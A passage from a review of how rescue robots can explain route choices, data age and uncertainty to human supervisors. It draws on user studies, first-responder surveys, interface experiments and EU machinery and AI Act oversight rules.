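User satisfaction is also a poor test of an explanation. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), users rated richer explanations as more complete (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons). They also rated the robot as more dependable, but that difference was not significant after the correction (p = 0.134). Neither rating measures whether the explanations were correct.

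### Do explanations make people accept mistakes?

Over-reliance means accepting what a machine does or says when one should have checked or refused. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested for it in people who could follow an explanation but generally couldn't verify it. High school graduates, about 25 for each type of explanation, judged a language model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned money for each correct judgement.

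| What came with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and written-out reasoning persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, but their figures support this only weakly. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 percentage points and of correct answers by almost 14. Full written-out reasoning did not change acceptance of wrong answers. Showing people arguments both for and against an answer lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7 points. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers,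 so chance could easily account for both the 4-point rise and the 7-point fall.

More worryingly, participants found the one-sided arguments helpful in 83% of cases, more often than any other kind of explanation. When they found the model's full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 67% judged correctly when they did not find it helpful. A supervisor's sense of understanding the robot may therefore be a poor sign that the robot is right.

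Palod and colleagues also cite earlier studies with clearer results. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree with an AI system more often, whether or not it was right. Kim and colleagues found the same for explanations by language models.

The 2018 map game can't settle the matter, because the robot could carry out all its plans. Two other rescue experiments had different results. In the Delft building search, explanations made people rely more on the virtual robot, but in the firefighting simulation, lists of possible good and bad results made people overrule the robots more often.

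Like the arguments for and against in the experiment by Palod and colleagues, those lists of results give a person some reason to doubt the machine's choice. Both effects were small, but together they suggest that a robot should state the main objection to its plan. A robot on route B could report, "I detect a wall in A, but thick smoke can look the same to my scanner." However, it can only report objections that its software can generate, and it would have none about D's floor.

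### Evidence, confidence and the age of data

A robot can attach evidence for its claim, such as a single photograph of the rubble in A, which needs much less bandwidth than video. Kim and colleagues found that providing sources made people less likely to rely on a language model's wrong answers. The evidence is most useful when it comes from a different sensor than the claim. For example, a camera image showing smoke would expose the laser scanner's mistake. A photograph can't show that a whole room is empty, though, and the task force at the World Trade Center misread even the video it had.

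The robot could also state how confident it is. In an experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, which Palod and colleagues cite, confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's reliability but did not improve their decisions. People still couldn't tell which of several answers with the same score were wrong. Language models also tend to overstate their confidence when they put it into words. If a robot reports that it is 90% sure A is blocked, and that figure is accurate, the commander knows that about one in ten such reports is wrong, but not whether this one is.

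The robot can more easily give reliable information about the age and origin of its data, because it can record both with each observation. "I saw A blocked 12 minutes ago" lets the commander consider what may have changed. Such labels could also reveal the error that the robot shares with the old map. If the display marked D's floor as "from the building plan, not observed", the commander would know that nobody had checked it. The robot would have to label every part of the route it relied on, including those on which the two models agreed.

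### A second source

A commander can also ask another robot, a drone or a firefighter to confirm a claim. This helps less if the two sources tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two robots each wrongly report a clear passage as blocked one time in ten. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same clear passage one time in a hundred. If they have the same scanner, and the second repeats half of the first one's errors, both will be wrong one time in twenty.

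Checking takes time, so the commander must choose which claims to check. If A is actually clear, the robot loses two minutes by taking B. If there is a one-in-ten chance of that, the expected loss is 12 seconds, so a check that takes longer isn't worthwhile for the robot's trip alone. It may be worthwhile if several crews will use the route. Before anyone walks through D, the commander should insist on having the floor checked, even if it takes several minutes, because a mistake could kill someone.

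### Letting the supervisor correct the robot

The commander sometimes has information that the robot lacks. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* describes RADAR, a planning assistant that lets a fire commander reject individual parts of an explanation. In the example, RADAR proposes alerting the fire chief before sending out large fire engines, and again before sending out rescuers. The commander doesn't expect these alerts and asks why they are needed. RADAR answers that its model requires an alert in both cases. The commander accepts this for the rescuers but not for the engines, so RADAR corrects its model and replans.

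*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a dialogue in which the person and the robot can correct each other. The person can interrupt at any time, and the robot asks a question when the person does something it did not predict. A language model works out which of them lacks a fact. If it is the person, the robot supplies the fact and asks the person to repeat it back, as people do to confirm radio messages.

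The proposal includes a planned experiment but no results. It also assumes that what each side knows is incomplete but correct, so the full truth is everything that either of them knows. This assumption suits the planned test, in which a person and a robot prepare a dinner party, but it fails when a commander with an old map says A is clear and the robot reports that it is blocked, because they can't both be right.

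The household robot handles some disagreements by looking again. If the user insists that a missing cup is there, a vision model searches the camera image and may suggest moving the robot for a better view. If the cup still isn't found, the software adds it because the user says it is there.

A rescue robot should be slower to accept a correction, since the supervisor may be relying on the old map. It could keep both its own claim and the supervisor's, each with its source and time, and check A again if that is safe. "A firefighter came out through A five minutes ago" would be a much stronger reason to change the record than "my map shows A as clear."

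The commander can dispute only what the robot has mentioned. On route D, the commander can reject the robot's statement that the door is open, but the robot has said nothing about the floor. To find the error about the floor, the commander would have to ask which parts of the route the robot has not observed.

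## Designing the supervisor's interface

The map could show the parts of a route the robot hasn't observed in grey from the start, so that a supervisor should not have to ask about them. For many such gaps in a supervisor's view, the robot already has the missing information, and the designer has to decide whether, when and how prominently to display it. Several research groups have recently tested displays meant to fill such gaps, mostly with people from universities and in missions lasting a few minutes.

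### Warning scores in a mock disaster

In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a robot should interpret its surroundings for its supervisor. The robot followed a set route through an outdoor mock disaster site, and the participant could take over the steering at any time. The screen showed a map made in advance, the camera picture, the robot's position and a radiation reading. In one of the two trials, it also showed scores between 0 and 1 for signs of human activity (such as scattered belongings), radiation, and laser scanner noise that could disable navigation. A warning sounded when a score rose.

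Each trial lasted five minutes, and each site had two victims, one near the route and one hidden behind obstacles away from it. Participants also repeatedly judged whether pairs of three-dimensional shapes were identical or mirror images, a task that simulated the other work people do in an emergency.

With the scores, the 14 people in the analysis reported a lower workload (p = 0.007), trusted their own picture of the situation more (p = 0.031) and switched control sooner when something changed (p = 0.040). They did not find significantly more victims (p = 0.102). The published statistics are consistent with only three people finding different numbers of victims in the two trials, all three finding more with the scores.

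These results are tentative. The researchers ran twelve such tests and did not correct for their number, because they regarded the study as exploratory. Multiplying the smallest p-value by twelve gives 0.084, so no result would remain significant after a strict correction. The trial with scores always used the same site layout, which six people thought was easier than the other layout and three thought was harder. The researchers also left out two of the original 16 participants. One of them never let the robot drive because she had "zero trust in any robot system", so excluding her is questionable in a study of trust.

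The faster switching may be due more to the warning sound than to the scores. But some participants waited for the sound to end before they took over, which delayed them by up to three seconds.

People who had little trust in the system mostly let the robot drive when they had no scores, but mostly steered it themselves when they had scores. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the scores made them confident enough to steer. If so, better information can make a supervisor intervene more, which is useful only when intervention is needed.

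A score also directs attention without giving a reason. If the robot reports 0.8 for human activity, the supervisor has to work out what it has detected. The message "Rucksack and shoe by the left wall" takes little more room on the screen, and the supervisor can look for both objects in the picture.

### What first responders want to know

For *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness* (2025), Ruan, Betta and colleagues asked 22 first responders from eight countries, including firefighters, medics and commanders, about such information. On average, they rated its usefulness at 3.6 out of 5 for understanding a situation and 3.9 for helping to predict unforeseen emergencies. The researchers recruited through their own professional networks, and most of the participants already liked robots, so other responders might be less enthusiastic.

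The respondents wanted to know what kind of event it was, where people were, which objects and hazards were nearby, and which paths were open. Junior responders concentrated on positions, distances and risks, while senior ones cared more about risks and the wider context, such as the nearest medical centre. The operator and the incident commander may therefore need different screens. For example, the operator has to know that a gas tank is 2 metres to the robot's left, while the commander needs to know that there is a tank and which crews are near it.

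On average, the respondents would trust such information if it was 74.6% accurate and would find it useful at 67.8%. These averages are hard to turn into a design rule because errors differ so much in their consequences. A false report of a victim wastes some of a crew's time. If a robot's "room clear" reports were right only 68% of the time, nearly a third of them could lead a crew to leave someone behind. One respondent, who gave no figure, would accept any accuracy as long as responders knew how reliable the information was.

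A more recent experiment shows that a good overall score can hide a dangerous error. In *Autonomous VR-Based Risk Detection for Situational Awareness in Dangerous Settings*, Eskandari, Indukuri and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot photograph a virtual workshop after an earthquake. GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images, then labelled the hazards. It found 18 of the 19 hazards and missed a cylinder behind another object. Four of its 22 labels were wrong, and two of those described things that were not in the picture, such as a container of flammable liquid.

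About 82% of the labels were therefore right, which is above the first responders' average threshold for trust. The 27 people who explored the workshop in virtual reality rated their confidence in the system at 4.16 out of 5, and all but one preferred the labelled version. But they always saw the unlabelled version first, and nobody measured whether the labels helped them notice hazards. The researchers used GPT-4o in late 2024. Current models probably make fewer mistakes, but they still can't label a cylinder that the camera didn't capture.

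### Glasses or a phone

*Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) compared two displays of the same information. Half of the 30 participants wore augmented-reality glasses, which draw graphics over the wearer's view of the room, and the others had a phone with a map. Participants shared a cluttered room with a robot dog, which went ahead and marked the tables where they had to solve word puzzles. Both displays showed the robot's position and the next 4.5 metres of its path.

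The researchers paused the experiment three times, blanked out the view and asked six questions. Each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness had one question about the robot and one about the surroundings. For example, participants had to recall where the robot was, whether it was getting closer, and whether it could hit them if they stood still.

The glasses helped people perceive the robot. At the first stop, 13 of the 15 people wearing the glasses knew where it was, compared with 7 of the 15 using a phone. The glasses did not help them understand or predict what the robot was doing. They also made no significant difference to what people noticed around them, such as a toy car that drove across their path or an obstacle at head height.

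Eye tracking suggests why. People with a phone spent 65% of their viewing time on its screen and 29% on the room. People with glasses spent only 35% on the small map in the corner of their view, but they spent another 28% on graphics drawn over the room and 30% on the room itself. Qu and colleagues recommend using such graphics sparingly. They expect practice to reduce the distraction, but have not tested this.

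These participants were in the same room as the robot, whereas a rescue supervisor is outside. The problem may well be worse for the supervisor, because arrows and labels on a video can cover the scene as well as distract from it.

### Software that chooses where to look

When there are several cameras, software can also select the pictures worth looking at. *Impact of Gaze-Based Interaction and Augmentation on Human-Robot Collaboration in Critical Tasks* (Jena, Reitmann and Topp, 2025) reports a test of this with 18 people in a simulated disaster area 83 metres long. Participants had to find the places that needed inspection, count the victims and hazards, and give each a low, medium or high priority. In one version, they directed the robot by turning their head and pressing a key. In the other, the software divided the view into six screens and blurred those that showed nothing important.

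| Measure | Head control | Software selects the screens |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 679 seconds | 274 seconds |
| Victims found | 20 of 54 | 47 of 54 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 54 | 33 |

These effects are large, but the two versions had different controls as well as different pictures. Participants complained that the robot turned slowly under head control, which would lengthen the search whether or not the screens were blurred. A fairer comparison would have used the second version's controls with all six screens sharp.

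Participants wanted the software to explain its choices, and they wanted to check those choices by looking at the other screens. They were right to ask, because the software could have blurred a screen with a victim on it. Jena and colleagues also found that people's heads pointed towards the sharp areas 67% of the time, and that the rest of the time they were often drawn to people or important objects further away. An interface could enlarge the selected picture and keep the others small but sharp, which would direct attention without removing evidence.

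### The cases compared

The table arranges the main cases by the four causes of a supervisor's restricted view.

| Cause | Where it caused trouble | What to show | What the robot should explain | When | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor sensor view | World Trade Center, German chemical plant | Tilt, headroom, close obstacles, video replay | Why it has stopped | At once | Weak: one experiment with hidden faults suggests that information helps |
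| Weak link | World Trade Center, German chemical plant | Last known position, time since contact | What it did while out of contact | On reconnecting | Field reports only |
| Old map | Map game, Minecraft searches | Changes, and areas not yet observed | Which changes make its route the best one | On leaving the agreed route | Moderate for understanding true corrections, none for catching false ones |
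| Limited attention | Italian tunnel, Brisbane searches | Stationary robots, unvisited areas, decisions waiting | Why it wants attention | When something changes | Small experiments show lower workload, but the evidence on victims found is weak |

The field cases clearly show that these problems exist, but there is much less evidence that the remedies work, so the following rules are based partly on judgement.

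### Changes to the map and the plan

The display should mark changes against the old map mainly because the old map looks complete. It needs at least three markings, for what the robot has confirmed, what it has found changed, and what it has not observed. Designers could easily forget the third marking because the robot has nothing to report in those areas. In Brisbane, that marking would have drawn attention to the unexplored side of the narrow gap.

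Ruan and colleagues cite an earlier system by Reardon and colleagues that detected changes automatically by comparing new laser scans with old ones. This method requires a scan from before the disaster, which most buildings probably lack. With an ordinary floor plan, the software would have to compare walls and doorways, and it could not distinguish a moved cupboard from rubble.

The main objection to marking changes on the map is clutter. A collapsed building may differ from its plan in hundreds of places, and the experiment with the glasses shows how much attention added graphics can take. The map should therefore show changes prominently only along routes that a robot or crew is using or might soon use, and faintly elsewhere. Marks should also fade with time, since Eskandari and colleagues warn that labels in a disaster can quickly become outdated.

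A robot should report when it leaves the agreed plan, because the supervisor approved that plan and is responsible for the result. But reporting every detour would produce too many alerts. The robot in the Minecraft search could make eight detours in 20 minutes, so three such robots could produce 24 alerts, or one every 50 seconds.

It would be better to send an alert only when a detour delays the robot beyond an agreed margin, takes it outside the approved area or reveals a danger to people. Other detours can simply appear on the map. A faulty sensor could cause a string of small detours, none of which triggers an alert, so the software should count them and raise an alert when there are unusually many.

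The robot usually does not need to wait for the supervisor's answer, because waiting only wastes time if the robot can turn back later. It should wait when the next step is hard to undo, such as dropping over a ledge or pushing through a door that may close behind it.

### Short reasons and complete ones

Most people in the Minecraft pilot tests didn't ask for explanations, so a robot that explains only on request will often leave its supervisor without one. Sending everything unasked would make the important parts hard to find. A sensible compromise is to send one sentence with the reason and let the supervisor open the evidence, the alternatives and the full list of changes with one touch.

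An explanation cannot always be both brief and complete. In the four-route example, the shortest justification for the robot's route may leave out a danger to firefighters, such as the fallen floor on route D.

The short message should therefore include any danger to people who might encounter it, even if it is unrelated to the robot's plan. Facts that are merely useful, such as the condition of a longer route that nobody intends to take, can be sent later. A badly damaged building has dangers everywhere, so this rule needs a limit. The message could cover only places where crews are working and routes that look attractive on the old map.

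Drawing the supervisor's attention to one thing makes it harder to keep track of the rest. A flashing alert about robot 2 makes the supervisor less likely to notice that robot 3 has been standing still for four minutes. The screen should show stopped robots and unvisited areas in a fixed place that alerts never cover.

### Age and confidence

The age of an observation is easy to show and hard to misunderstand. "Seen 12 minutes ago" is better than "seen at 14:20" because a busy supervisor does not have to do the subtraction. The interface has to count from when the observation was made, rather than from when the message arrived. Otherwise, a report that waited five minutes for a radio link would look new.

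The case for showing confidence scores is less clear. The first responder who would accept any accuracy reasonably wanted to know how reliable the information was. But a percentage helps only if the designers have checked it under similar conditions, and test halls rarely resemble smoky, dusty rescue sites. Confidence scores have also failed to improve people's decisions in at least one experiment.

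Until designers have such checks, the robot should report which sensors it used. It can record "laser only" or "laser and camera" without estimating anything, and a supervisor who knows that a laser can register thick smoke as a wall can draw the right conclusion. Supervisors need training for this, because without it "laser only" is no more informative than a percentage.

### When the link drops

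No single behaviour suits every loss of contact. A robot that stops may burn or block a narrow passage that a crew needs. Going back towards the entrance often restores the signal, but the Solem robot lost contact at the World Trade Center while already on its way out. Continuing the search makes sense in a large empty building, where a few minutes without a signal may do no harm.

Before the robot goes in, the supervisor should choose what it will do if it loses its link, and the screen should keep showing that choice. A cautious default would be to wait one minute and then retrace the path to the last point with a signal. Without a link, the robot should not open doors, turn valves or enter an area where people are working.

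When contact is lost, the interface should cover the frozen video with the time since contact, because a frozen picture can look live. The robot's symbol should also become an area showing where the robot could be. At 0.3 metres a second, a robot can travel 36 metres in two minutes, and a supervisor who does not know what it will do would have to consider every passage within that distance. If the robot follows an agreed fallback, the supervisor has to consider only one path.

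Text may still get through when video can't. A link carrying 1,000 bits a second can send a 400-character alert, about 3,200 bits, in a little over three seconds. When the robot reconnects, it should first report any dangers to people, then its position and what it did, and send pictures last.

Researchers do not seem to have compared these options in a rescue experiment. The default of one minute is a guess, and a team would have to adjust it to the building and the robot.

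### An alert for a robot that leaves its route

Suppose the supervisor has approved route A in the four-route example. The robot finds it blocked and takes B, although in this case it has not yet seen the far end of B. The alert could read:

When a robot changes route, the interface can explain the change and let the supervisor intervene. For example, a message might say that Robot 2 is leaving route A for route B because rubble blocks A just inside the entrance, as detected by laser and camera 20 seconds ago, and include a photo. It would also say that Robot 2 will arrive 2 minutes later than planned, that the last 8 metres of B have not yet been seen, and that the floor on route D has fallen, which is a danger to crews. Robot 2 will go on unless the supervisor stops it, and if the link drops, it will wait 1 minute and come back. The supervisor can respond using buttons labelled "Stop",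 "Why not another route?" and "I have other information".

The whole alert is about 80 words long and takes perhaps 20 seconds to read, so the first line, which gives the change of plan, has to be enough for someone who reads no further. The interface could also read this line aloud. In the survey, 21 of the 22 first responders wanted to receive information visually, 19 by sound and 11 by vibration. The "Stop" button must work while the voice is still speaking, so that nobody waits for it to finish, as people did in the mock disaster.

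The supervisor's most likely question is what is wrong with A. The second line contains the answer, along with the sensors used and the age of the observation. The supervisor can check the claim against the photograph without asking for anything more.

Knowing that the delay is two minutes helps the supervisor decide whether to question the detour. The delay also matters to anyone waiting for the robot's report, such as a crew standing by with a stretcher.

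The warning about D is for the crews, as explained above. The alert also includes the line about the unseen part of B because the rest of the alert supports the robot's decision. This line gives the supervisor a specific reason for doubt, and perhaps something to ask a firefighter who knows that end of the building.

The robot then states what will happen if nobody responds. This keeps it from standing idle when the supervisor is busy and lets the supervisor know that silence counts as consent. The sentence about the link is the easiest to cut, because the screen already shows the fallback.

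The second button lets the supervisor ask about a particular alternative. The third opens a short form for the new information, its source and its time. The software keeps this entry beside the robot's own record.

The alert's weakness is that it would look almost the same and sound just as reasonable if both sensors were wrong. Only a test that mixes true and false alerts would show whether the alert helps.

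### What EU law requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) already deals with some of these questions by setting safety requirements for machinery. It does not apply to weapons, machines specially designed for military or police purposes, or research machines built for temporary use in laboratories. It also excludes means of transport by air, which probably covers most drones. It has no exception for fire or rescue services, so it applies to ordinary ground robots made for them. A university that builds a robot and uses it itself counts as the manufacturer, and the laboratory exclusion does not cover a robot built for use in collapsed buildings.

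The regulation also introduces a supervisory function for autonomous mobile machines. According to *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary by CEMA, an association of agricultural machinery makers, the robot must send information and alerts to a supervisor, who can stop and restart it. This supervisor's role is close to that of a rescue supervisor, although a robot is much easier to watch in a field than in a ruin.

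Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires designers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools" (INNOQ, *Article 14*). The guide *EU AI Act human oversight* lists five abilities that the oversight measures must give the person in charge, starting with the ability to understand what the system can and can't do and to monitor its operation. The organisation using the system, which here would often be a fire service, must provide people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act also covers over-reliance, which it calls automation bias, and the power to stop or override the system (IAPP, *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*).

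However, Article 14 now applies to robots indirectly. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery to the part of the AI Act's list where the Act's detailed requirements do not apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission's *Article 14* page uses the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, which includes the amendments.

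The AI Act still directly covers a separate list of high-risk uses, and its requirements for them apply from 2 December 2027. Software that ranks casualties for treatment could fall under that list even if the robot carrying it does not.

The new requirements for machinery will cover only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, either as products in their own right or as safety components of products. The Omnibus narrows the second category to components whose purpose, as defined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. It excludes systems meant only for user assistance or automation. Software that stops a robot from hitting a firefighter would presumably qualify, but a manufacturer could argue that the route planner is automation and that the program writing the explanations is user assistance. The software that most affects a supervisor's understanding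 might then fall outside the oversight requirements.

If these laws are read strictly, the supervisor of a robot in rubble may not be able to have the view they describe. The supervisor can receive information and alerts only while the link holds, and a stop command can't reach a robot that has lost contact. Even with a working link, the view can be as limited as it was at the German plant. Defining effective oversight as a continuous and complete view would rule out rescue robots where they are most useful.

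A more workable reading starts from the duty to understand the system's limitations. A supervisor in the street can't see the far end of route B, but can know that nobody has seen it, how old the rest of the information is and what the robot will do if it loses its signal. An interface can provide this information even when the robot is in rubble. When the Commission writes the new requirements for machinery, it could specify how a robot should behave when it loses contact, because the supervisor can do least then.
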